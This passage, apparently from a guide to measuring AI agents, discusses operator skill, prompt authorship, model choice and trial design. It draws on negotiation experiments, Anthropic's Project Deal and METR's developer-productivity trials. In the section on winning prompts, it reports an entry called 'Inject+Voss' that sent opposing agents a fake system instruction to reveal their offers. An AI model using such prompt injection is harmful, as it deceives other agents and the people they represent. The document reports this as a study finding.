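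The chatbot failed in 64% of conversations with the most skilled users and 24% of those with the least skilled. The most skilled users set harder tasks, with an average difficulty of 3.1 out of 5 compared with 1.5 for the least skilled, and they objected when something went wrong. Among failures, 85.6% were invisible for the least skilled users and 22.1% for the most skilled, meaning that the conversation seemed to end well although the answer missed what the user needed. Multiplying the rates gives about 21 invisible failures per 100 conversations for the least skilled users and 14 for the most skilled.

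The labels exaggerate the link between skill and noticing failures, because the labelling model rated skill partly by whether the user pushed back and refined the request, and pushing back also makes a failure visible. The labels also describe conversations, so the same person could count as skilled in one and unskilled in another. Even so, about one in five conversations in the least skilled group went wrong with no sign that the user had noticed, and such a user would probably report that things were going well. Similarly, experienced software developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

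This evidence is indirect, because it concerns people's judgement of results and not of their own skill. A questionnaire is still useful for describing the operators. Factual questions, such as how many hours a week someone uses an agent and for what, let readers compare the operators with their own staff. Questions about job experience should be separate from questions about AI. Potts and Sudhof point out that the well-known studies in which novices gained most from AI measured job experience, while their own study measured skill with AI.

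### Three hundred authors and one used car

The best evidence on instructing agents comes from negotiation, where each agent's result is a sum of money. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate the price of a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles. Each participant wrote one set for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over how to divide $4,000. If they failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

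Everyone had the same goal, because the bonus was one-thousandth of the average gain of a participant's two agents. For example, a participant whose buyer paid $19,000 (a $3,000 gain) and whose seller got $19,500 (a $1,500 gain) earned $2.25. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting. However, an even split earned $2.00, so another hour of practice might have added only a few cents. Some of the differences between participants may therefore come from how much they cared.

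eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* gives more of the method. eLLMo sells simulated shoppers that run on written descriptions of customers, so it benefits from the finding that wording matters. According to its summary, 299 people wrote instructions and 304 others negotiated with each other directly. Every agent ran on the same model, and the buyers' agents met the sellers' agents in a round robin, with up to 12 rounds of offers in each negotiation.

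The round robin helps to separate skill from luck. A seller's agent that gets a high price once may have met a weak buyer or had a lucky run, but if it gets high prices from many buyers, its instructions are the likely reason. Statisticians can then split each result into parts:

seller's share = average + effect of the seller's author + effect of the buyer's author + remainder

According to eLLMo, the two prompt authors account for about 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the money. Imas and colleagues report that the text of the prompts explains 63%. They measured the text with embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. A list that long can fit chance patterns among 300 authors, so the 63% is convincing only if they checked it on prompts left out of the fit. The authors' personal characteristics, including demographics, personality, attitudes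 to risk and negotiating experience, explain 16.9%.

If the figures are comparable, personal characteristics account for less than a quarter of the 73% that depends on the author. A company that picks operators by their CVs and a personality test would miss most of what makes them good or bad at instructing an agent. eLLMo describes the whole remaining 83% as systematic but unmeasured, but by its own figures, about 27 of those points come from chance and from how particular agents happened to match up. Only about 56 points are therefore systematic but unmeasured.

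The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own goal. The 56 points may not measure this ability alone, because they are what remains after subtracting everything the researchers could measure, and they could also include effort, interest and time spent on practice runs. A direct test of how well people instruct an agent avoids this problem.

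Skill at bargaining in person was a poor guide to skill at instructing an agent. According to eLLMo, women got worse results than men when they sold the car themselves, but their selling agents did better than the men's. About 35% of the deals between people split the money evenly, compared with about 14% of those between agents. Results varied modestly more between agents than between people. eLLMo reports 16.5% more variance, which means a standard deviation about 8% larger.

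Imas and colleagues report that better models made little difference, though their slides give no figure. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four models with human negotiators, also found no improvement with better models. The models tended to settle near one end of the range of possible deals, however strong or weak their position was. But Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which weaker seller agents lost up to 14% in profit compared with negotiations between equally capable agents. So the effect of the model seems to depend on which models are compared and what they are negotiating over.

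### What the winning prompts contained

The car experiment shows that it matters who writes the instructions, but an operator also needs to know what good instructions look like. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, collected many sets of instructions by holding a competition. They recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries through LinkedIn and negotiation courses. The participants' 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations, and each agent met every other agent twice in each scenario.

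GPT-4.5 scored every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and interest in the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pushing one's own interests. Warm agents earned more than cold ones because they reached agreement more often. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at completed deals, warm agents had earned fewer points and dominant agents more. For example, a warm agent that closes 90% of its negotiations and gets 48 points from each deal would average about 43 points per negotiation, while a dominant one that closes 70% and gets 55 points from each deal would average 38.5.

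Two entries described in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) differed in their instructions and results. "The Art of the Deal" instructed the agent to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents kept walking away from it. "Therapist 2.0" instructed the agent to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. This agent did well at reaching deals, claiming value and leaving the other side satisfied.

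The overall winner, NegoMate, followed instructions to prepare before each negotiation by working out its role and goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a planning agent of this kind that also hid its reasoning from the other side. It earned the most points in negotiations over several issues and the second-highest satisfaction ratings of all the agents. Instructions to prepare may add less today, because most leading models now reason before they answer without being told to.

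Another entry, "Inject+Voss", sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction to list its opening, middle and final offers, with a promise that nobody on the other side would see them. It was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for the other side's satisfaction, and it lost the competition because the ranking counted both. If the organisers had scored only the price, its author might have looked like one of the most skilled operators. A company that tests operators therefore has to decide beforehand whether to count suppliers' dissatisfaction against them.

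Nobody assigned the participants to write warm or cold prompts, so those who wrote warm ones may also have given better instructions in other respects. A cleaner test would run the same prompt with and without the friendly sentences. The satisfaction ratings came from AI agents, whose ratings correlated with people's at 0.576 and so account for about a third of the variation in people's ratings.

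### Project Deal

In December 2025, AI agents traded second-hand goods for 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco, each with a budget of $100. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style, and the answers went into their agent's instructions. Participants had no other part in writing the prompts. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and nobody could step in.

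Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented every participant. In the other two, each had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know this. Afterwards they exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

This design measures the effect of the model well because every market had the same people, goods and instructions. People closed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. In one market, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and in another, an Opus agent sold the same bike to the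 same buyer for $65. Anthropic points out that deals weren't assigned at random, so part of the price gap may come from Opus finding better opportunities.

The people with the weaker model, Haiku, mostly didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is exactly fair, and people with Opus gave 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. If people can't tell that their agent got them a worse deal, their satisfaction is poor evidence of their skill as operators.

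Some participants had asked for a friendly style, and others wanted their agents to bargain hard. Claude read the interviews and marked who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Sellers who had done so got about $6 more for their goods, almost entirely because their asking prices were about $26 higher. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, on the selling price after allowing for the asking price, or on what buyers paid. Anthropic concluded that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions in this experiment.

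### How the model and the author can both matter

Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its result and that of Imas and colleagues. But the two trials gave operators very different amounts of influence.

| | *Agentic Interactions* | Negotiation competition | Project Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the instructions | Each participant | Each participant | An AI system, from an interview |
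| Practice before the start | Unlimited simulations | Test round, then five days of revision | None |
| What the researchers compared | Authors and their full prompts | Warmth and dominance of prompts | Two models, and one kind of instruction |

In Project Deal, the interview probably reduced the effect of differences in the operators' skill. It asked for a lowest price, which some people might have forgotten to set, and people who write unclear instructions did not have to write any. All 69 agents therefore started with reasonably complete instructions in a similar form. Agents with similar instructions will get similar results, even if their operators would have written very different prompts on their own.

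The interview may also have lost information. One participant's agent bought the same snowboard he already owned, and he had no chance to correct it. MIT Sloan reports that in an experiment with DALL-E 3, an older image generator, letting AI rewrite people's prompts cut performance by 58%, often because the rewriting added details or changed the meaning. The task was to reproduce a target image, where any added detail makes the match worse, so an interview about unwanted furniture should do much less harm.

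Project Deal also compared only one feature of the instructions, whether they asked for hard bargaining. The competition suggests that hard bargaining has opposing effects, since a dominant agent gets better terms but loses more deals. Planning, walk-away prices and knowledge of the other side could still matter a lot. Higher asking prices, which participants did control, were associated with higher selling prices, though people may simply have asked more for better goods.

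Anthropic's p-values can also be used to calculate how large an effect its non-significant results are compatible with. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more, with a 95% interval from about $3.30 less to about $4.50 more. That range includes a saving of $2.45, the full advantage of the stronger model. For aggressive sellers, the interval for the chance of a sale runs from about 8 points lower to 18 points higher, which includes the estimated 7-point advantage of Opus. So the trial can't show that bargaining instructions matter less than the model.

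The intervals for the effect of instructions are wide because each person kept the same instructions in all four markets. Anthropic had to measure that effect by comparing different people with different goods, whereas it could measure the model's effect by comparing the same person under two models. A trial designed to measure both effects equally well would give each participant a self-written prompt in one market and an interview prompt in another, and would randomly assign the stronger and weaker model within each.

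*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, uses this type of design, separately varying the capability of the model, the company that supplies it and the prompt. Its agents all learn the rules of the game but not the best strategy. The paper warns that its results describe behaviour under a common set of prompts. The same warning applies to Project Deal, whose figures show how much the model matters when everyone's instructions are about equally good. A firm whose staff write their own prompts could see larger differences between people.

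### When operators make a good agent worse

In all three negotiation trials, people had no influence once the bargaining began. In an ordinary office, people can accept, change or reject what the agent proposes, so their ability to notice errors matters more.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 243 people who played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips with private values and tried to gain by exchanging them over nine turns. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI system, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An Advisor suggested a move, a Coach commented on the player's planned move, and a Delegate made the move for the player. Players could also act without the help.

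On its own, the AI system traded better than people did, but groups gained significantly more only when they had the Delegate. The AI's proposals created more value than people's own, but players with the Advisor or the Coach changed, overrode or ignored many of them, and their results fell back towards those of people without help. Players still liked the Advisor best, with 44% preferring it and 19% preferring the Delegate. A company that let its staff choose how to work with the agent would probably have ended up with the less profitable arrangement.

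When some players delegated, those who acted without help gained 21.6% more, because the Delegate made offers that were good for both sides. Zhu and colleagues describe the gain to the players who delegated as only suggestive. A trial that measures only the people with the agent can therefore miss part of its effect, and a comparison group that trades with them may do better than it would have alone.

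The chip game favours the agent because it has a known right answer and the AI has all the information that its player has. The lamp shop's assistant may know things the agent doesn't, such as that a customer is a friend of the owner or that the warehouse flooded this morning, so overriding the agent will be right more often there. Some players may also have knowingly accepted a smaller gain to avoid a risky offer. Still, the game shows why a team can't assume that adding a person to a capable agent improves the result, and why the test for noticing errors should count how often the operator rejects good work.

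### Operators for each kind of claim

| Claim | Operators | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Several people who do well on all three tests | Practice until scores on new tasks stop rising |
| Typical-use | A random sample of the people who will use the agent | What an ordinary buyer would give |
| Hands-off | Nobody during the run, but several authors for the instruction | Enough to connect and check the tools |

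For a *ceiling claim*, the team wants operators who know the job, instruct the agent well and catch mistakes. Few people can do all three, so a pair often works better, such as the experienced assistant with the engineer. The supplier's own staff are suitable, provided the report says who they were. The team should choose the operators by their test scores before the trial. If it tries ten operators and reports the best one's result, part of that result will be luck, as when a team reports the best of many versions.

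To support a *typical-use claim*, a trial needs operators drawn from the people who will do the work, including those who dislike AI. Volunteers are a poor substitute. Suppose 12 of a firm's 40 customer service staff volunteer and resolve 70% of their emails with the agent, while the other 28 would resolve 58%. The trial result is 70%, but the firm gets about 62% once everybody uses the agent. Anthropic describes its participants as self-selected, and they also worked for Anthropic, which makes the model. The team can instead draw names from the staff list and record who refuses. It should draw as many people as it can, since a thousand emails handled by two operators are still evidence about only two people.

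Novices suit narrower claims about what happens in a user's first days or whether a product works for people without any skill. Project Deal suggests that building an intake interview into the scaffold could help such people. A supplier should test the agent in the form it sells, whether that includes an interview or only an empty text box. Comparing novices' results with and without the interview shows how much of the operators' work it can do.

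Testing a *hands-off claim* still needs an operator, because somebody has to write the instruction. In the study by Imas and colleagues, participants couldn't intervene while their agents bargained, but who had written the instructions still accounted for most of the variation in the results. A hands-off trial with a single prompt therefore tests the prompt's author as well as the model. The team could have five people write the short instruction independently, then run all five versions and report the spread.

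Training should also match the claim being tested. Vaccaro and colleagues' competition is a good model for practice that carries over to new work. Participants refined their agents on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted them for an unseen negotiation over a used table. After getting the results, they had five days to revise, with a rental contract added to the practice material, and the final round included an employment contract that nobody had practised on. The organisers warned them not to fit their prompts too closely to the practice cases. The lamp shop could likewise let its staff practise on refunds, then test them on refunds and courier claims. For a typical-use trial, the supplier should provide only the written guide that customers get.

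None of these studies measured how much each further hour of training helps, so a team has to measure this itself. Suppose a dozen lamp shop assistants resolve an average of 52 emails per 100 before any training, and 65, 69 and 70 after one, two and three days. For each assistant, a day of training costs about $200 in wages, and each extra email resolved per 100 saves the shop about $30 a month. The first day pays for itself in about two weeks, the second in less than two months, and the third in almost seven. A shop whose assistants stay for half a year should therefore stop training after two days.

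## Building a fair comparison

Suppose that after the tuning and training, the lamp shop's agent resolves 70 emails in 100. The owner still can't tell whether the agent was worth buying, because that depends on how the shop would have done otherwise. The alternative could be the staff working alone, last year's cheaper model, or the same agent before anyone spent 60 hours on its instructions, and each comparison needs a different trial.

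| What the trial compares | What the owner learns | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Agent against staff working as before | Whether the agent could take over the work | Emails, time allowed, grading |
| Staff with the agent against staff without it | How much the agent helps its users | Emails and kind of staff |
| New model against old | Whether to pay for the upgrade | Scaffold, operators, token limit |
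| Same model after little and much tuning | Whether more setup work would pay | Model, operators, held-out emails |
| Skilled against unskilled operators | Whether to train people | Model, scaffold, emails |

### Comparing the agent with people

The time limit can determine whether agents or people score higher. In 2024, METR gave AI agents and 61 machine-learning experts the same research tasks under equivalent conditions. With two hours, every agent did better than the people. With eight hours, the people passed the best agents, and they kept improving with more time. Those agents are long out of date, but the result of a trial today can still depend on when it stops, so the limit should match the time available for the real job.

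Grading matters as much. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which people judge whether an agent's work on a project is as good as a paid professional's. To save money, the Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human judges' 3.3%. The same judge then passed far too much of the work of two newer models. A shop that uses a model to grade its agent's replies should have a person regrade a sample every time the agent changes.

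Testing an agent against a fixed standard takes less work than using a comparison group, but it doesn't show whether the agent is worse than the staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Real employees sometimes fall short of such a standard too, so a fair comparison also requires somebody to grade the staff's work against it, without knowing who did it.

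The staff in the comparison also need a fair chance. If an engineer builds the agent a better order lookup, the staff could use it too. Suppose they resolve 85 of every 100 emails with the old lookup and 90 with the new one. A trial that gives the new lookup only to the agent overstates the agent's performance relative to the staff by 5 percentage points.

### Comparing models, effort and operators

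A fair test of a new model against an old one uses the old scaffold for both, or runs each model in both scaffolds. Many published trends come from tests that did neither. Human Progress, a website that republished the Center for AI Safety's results, reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 16.1%. The newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so better models can't account for the whole rise. The gap between Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3% in the same round, is better evidence of a difference between models, provided both had the same scaffold.

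To compare levels of effort, the team has to keep a copy of the agent from before the tuning. In the lamp shop example, the supplier's engineers reached 90% and the assistant reached 65%, but the engineers had both spent more time on the scaffold and operated the agent themselves. The shop can separate the two effects by giving the assistant the engineers' scaffold. If the assistant then reaches 85%, the scaffold accounts for 20 of the 25 points and the operator for 5.

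Operators are harder to compare because the shop can't assign skill at random. People who are already good with AI chose to learn it, and they may be faster at everything. But the shop can randomly choose who takes a training course first and compare them with those still waiting for a place, much as Project Deal randomly assigned the stronger model. This measures the effect of training, which the shop can buy.

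### Crossing the factors

When a team wants to know about several factors, it can run every combination. With two models, two scaffolds and two kinds of operator, that makes eight:

| Emails resolved per 100 | Old scaffold, beginner | Old scaffold, practised operator | New scaffold, beginner | New scaffold, practised operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 52 | 68 | 72 | 78 |
| Model B | 57 | 73 | 77 | 83 |

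Model B is 5 points better than model A in every column. The new scaffold adds 20 points for beginners and 10 for practised operators, an average of 15. Practice adds 16 points with the old scaffold and 6 with the new one. The new scaffold therefore makes up for some of an operator's lack of practice, and a shop that buys it has less reason to pay for training. Testing one factor at a time would not have shown this. A shop that compared scaffolds using only its best operator would have found a gain of 10 points and might have decided not to buy the new one.

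Crossing the factors also takes fewer emails. Suppose each of the eight combinations handles 100 emails, or 800 in total. Every email then counts towards all three comparisons, because 400 went to each model, 400 to each scaffold and 400 to each kind of operator. The margin of error on each average effect is about 6 points either way. If the shop instead started from one setup and changed one factor at a time, it would need 1,600 emails for the same precision, with 400 for the starting setup and 400 for each of the three changes.

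With 800 emails, the shop can clearly detect the scaffold's 15-point effect but not the model's 5-point effect. It would need about 2,600 emails, or 65 days' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Interactions need even more. The scaffold's effects on beginners and on practised operators differ by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. That margin is twice as wide as for an average effect, so measuring the interaction equally well takes four times as many emails. A team with few emails should cross the factors but expect firm answers only about large effects.

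The shop can switch the model or scaffold from one email to the next, but not the operator's skill, because a trained person can't go back to being a beginner. Each skill level therefore needs its own people, and the number of people limits how much the trial can show.

### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known comparison of people working with and without AI is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 16 developers who maintain public software projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway. Between February and June 2025 they completed 246 tasks of about two hours each.

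Each developer first listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The order matters because AI can change what people choose to do and how they count it. If METR had counted finished pieces of work, a developer who split one change into three would have looked three times as productive. Defining the tasks before the coin flip prevents most of this, though a developer could still do a task more thoroughly with AI.

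When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, so the comparison is between having access to AI and not having it. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In a sample of screen recordings, developers didn't use AI in 16% of the tasks that allowed it, and they used it in 3 of the 54 tasks that prohibited it.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression, which separates the effect of AI from the difficulty of the task:

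log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI)

"AI" is 1 when the task allowed it and 0 otherwise. The estimate of b was about 0.174, and e^0.174 is 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. Without the forecast in the equation, the estimate is 34% longer. The tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the other tasks.

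Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, that means they believed it took 80 minutes with AI when it actually took 119. Experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers were good at judging how long one task would take compared with another, so their error was specifically about the effect of AI.

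METR (2025) thought that the misjudgement was a much more robust finding than the slowdown. The interval for the slowdown supports this, since it only just excludes zero but is far from the 20% saving that developers believed they had made. METR also suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for later models.

In the recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting, and checking results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew well, which fits what they told METR about the AI not knowing the unwritten history of their projects. Developers on new or unfamiliar projects could well have gained time.

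### The dispute over experience

Critics argued that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before, and METR's training was a 30-minute call followed by occasional tips. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, thought the trial mainly showed how steep the learning curve is. Habits may also be part of the explanation. Ruby, one of the 16 developers, wrote that much of the time AI had saved in the past went on social media, because breaks taken while the AI worked lasted far longer than it needed. Ruby added that this happened much less during the trial.

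Becker and colleagues found no learning curve in the first 50 hours. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. After watching the recordings, Becker and colleagues also thought the developers used Cursor about as well as METR's own researchers did.

Only two developers are known to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours before the trial, too few to estimate a learning curve. The paper originally counted one, who was about 25% faster with AI. After it came out, a second developer told METR that their original answers were mistaken and that they had used Cursor for over 100 hours. That developer was slower with AI, and including their tasks brings the group's 25% gain down to roughly zero.

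Low skill also can't be the whole explanation. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who noticed that it slowed them down could have stopped using it and lost nothing. They kept using it because they thought it helped or, as some reported, because it made the work less tiring. In that sense, the trial measured how well developers noticed errors, including errors about their own speed, as much as how well they instructed an agent.

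The key question is whether the benefits arrive after 50 hours or after 500. The trial couldn't answer it because it randomized only which tasks allowed AI, not how much experience participants had. Comparing experienced users' own work with and without AI can also mislead. People who rely on AI for a year may become slower at working without it, which would make AI appear to save more time.

### The follow-up

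METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It used the same method but paid developers $50 an hour. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who came from a wider range of projects, did over 800 tasks. In February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they did not trust the result.

For the original developers, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. People soon misread the 18% as showing that AI makes developers 18% more productive, an error that Bowley (2026) corrected in *METR's developer productivity research*. The 18% estimate comes from only ten people, and METR calls the data very weak evidence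 for the size of any change.

The trouble was with who took part and what they brought.

| Problem | What METR saw | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Developers stayed away | More of them refused to do half their work without AI | Savings look too small |
| Developers withheld tasks | 30% to 50% kept back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI | Savings look too small |
| Pay fell to a third | Probably made both of these worse | Savings look too small |
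| Developers left tasks unfinished | One finished none of the tasks that barred AI | Savings look too small if they dropped the longest tasks |
| Developers ran several agents at once | They worked on something else while an agent was busy and couldn't say how long a task took | Unclear |

Withholding tasks can substantially change a trial's estimate. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, for a total saving of 60 of the 200 hours, or 30%. If the developer dreads doing the second kind by hand and submits only 10 of those 40, the trial covers 140 hours of work and the measured saving is 24 hours, or 17%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the developer withheld most of the tasks on which AI helps most.

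METR therefore treats its estimates as a likely lower bound and thinks developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than they did a year earlier. It bases this on conversations with participants, the kind of evidence its first trial had undermined, so the direction is more credible than any particular number.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the public data and found that AI saved 6% of the time across all the tasks. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved 25%. To allow roughly for the missing data, TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers had stayed out and would have gained more, which gives a saving of about 20%.

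With TFD's rounded figures, the estimate for tasks is 9.5%, the average of 6% and 13% (6% plus the 7-point gap between the two kinds of task). The estimate for developers is 28.5%, the average of the best developer's 25% and 32% (25% plus the same 7 points). The two estimates average 19%. About 14 of those 19 points come from the estimate based on the single best developer, and TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. TFD says that these choices lean towards high savings and that the 20% is not a best guess. The figure is useful as a check on METR's explanation, because it shows that plausible missing data could hide a saving three times as large as the one in the data.

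### What METR did next

One way around the problem is to ask people how much AI has changed their work, as METR (2026) did in a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median answers were that they worked three times as fast and that their work was 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. The speed and value estimates differ because people use AI for tasks that were never worth doing by hand, such as making an elaborate chart of minor data. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's trial found a slowdown around that time, though it studied different people and measured time, not value.

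METR has doubts about the answers. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR suggests asking people how much money they would want to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them at random. This would give people a reason to answer honestly. It would also create a comparison group that had agreed to its price beforehand, which might avoid the refusals that spoiled the follow-up.

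Companies can also look at their own records. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft in early 2026 as it introduced two coding agents. Adopters merged about 24% more pull requests (code changes that a colleague has reviewed) than they would have otherwise, and the gain lasted through the four months of the study. The engineers were not randomly assigned to use the agents. Those who already produced more code were more likely to try one, and having a manager who used one raised the odds of trying it by 82%. An analyst therefore has to estimate what adopters would have done without the agents, and can never be sure of accounting for everything that led them to adopt. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that merged pull requests are not the same as value. The engineers already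 had other AI tools, so the 24% is the gain on top of those.

A fair comparison is even harder to make for a whole company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic, but there is no equivalent company working without AI to compare it with. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't weigh these for themselves.

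METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) reports a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of their own working time to speed up the same model-training program. Participants were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

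This design removes most of the follow-up's problems. Nobody has to work without AI, nobody can hold back a task, and counting only the person's active hours avoids the question of how to treat time when an agent is working alone. But the pilot answers a narrower question. It shows what the newer model adds to the older one on one task, not how much either model saves compared with no AI. The task also suits AI well, because an agent can measure a program's running time repeatedly.

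This is probably the most useful of METR's designs for the lamp shop to copy, because the shop won't go back to working without AI and its next decision will be about an upgrade. It can give twenty assistants the same 30 emails, assign the model at random, and record how many minutes each assistant spends.

### Counting operators as well as tasks

Twenty assistants with 30 emails each produce 600 results, but these carry less information than 600 results from 600 different people. Emails that one assistant handles tend to go well or badly together. A standard formula gives the number of independent results that would be worth as much:

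effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the number of tasks per operator, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between operators. The formula holds because each result is correlated with the m − 1 others from the same operator, which makes the average of all the results less certain by the factor in brackets.

If 10 operators handle 20 emails each and ρ is 0.1, the effective sample is 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 200 / 2.9, or about 69 emails. If the operators resolve 70% of the emails, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, compared with 6 if the 200 emails are treated as independent. A ρ of 0.1 is not extreme, since it corresponds to operators whose true success rates typically lie within about 14 points of the average.

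| Emails | Operators | Emails per operator | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 69 |
| 400 | 10 | 40 | 82 |
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 105 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 138 |

Doubling the emails raises the effective sample from 69 to 82, while doubling the operators without adding emails raises it to 105. With ten operators, the effective sample cannot exceed 10 / 0.1, or 100, however many emails are added.

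When instructions matter more, the limit is tighter. In the car negotiations run by Imas and colleagues, the two prompt authors accounted for about 73% of the variation in results. If each side's author accounts for half of that, ρ for the sellers' authors is about 0.36, and a thousand negotiations with ten such authors give about as much information as 27 independent ones.

Operators cost money too, because somebody has to recruit and train them. The cheapest way to reach a given precision is to give each operator this many tasks:

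m = √( (cost per operator / cost per task) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

At the lamp shop, a day of training costs $200 in wages, and each email takes six minutes, which costs $2.50. With a ρ of 0.1, the best number of emails per operator is √(80 × 9), or about 27. If the shop has money left, it should add operators rather than lengthen the trial.

The penalty is largest when each operator works in only one group. If every operator handles some emails with the agent and some without, as in METR's trials, a fast operator is fast in both groups and the difference cancels out. The agent may still help some people more than others, and that variation does not cancel out. METR's main intervals treat the 246 tasks as separate results, which is reasonable for a conclusion about those 16 developers. When Becker and colleagues resampled developers, and then tasks within each developer, the interval became somewhat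 wider. The wider interval is the right one for applying the result to other developers.

### One shop and nothing to randomise

An owner with one shop and one assistant has no group of operators to assign at random. If customers write separately, as they do to the lamp shop, the owner can still flip a coin for each email to decide whether the old agent or the new one answers it. A shop that sells from shelves can't run two versions of its agent at once, because all its customers see the same prices and buy from the same stock.

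An agent's owner can test a change by switching it on and off over randomly chosen periods, which statisticians call a switchback design. Medicine has a similar trial in which a single patient alternates between a drug and a placebo.

1. Choose a period that is long enough for the change to show, such as a week.
2. Put neighbouring weeks into pairs and flip a coin for each pair to decide which week gets the change. Pairing keeps the Christmas rush from landing on one side.
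3. Write the schedule down before the start, so that nobody can move the change into the weeks that look busy.
4. Leave the first day or two of each week out of the measurement, because the previous week's orders are still arriving.
5. Subtract the week without the change from the week with it, in each pair.

Suppose the shop does this for twelve weeks with a tool that shows the agent what each item cost. Profit is higher with the tool in five of the six pairs, by $90, $40, $110, $60 and $30, and lower by $20 in the sixth, an average gain of about $52 a week. If the tool had no effect, each difference would have been equally likely to have the opposite sign, which gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns. Only two of them have a total at least as large as the real one, so a gain this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

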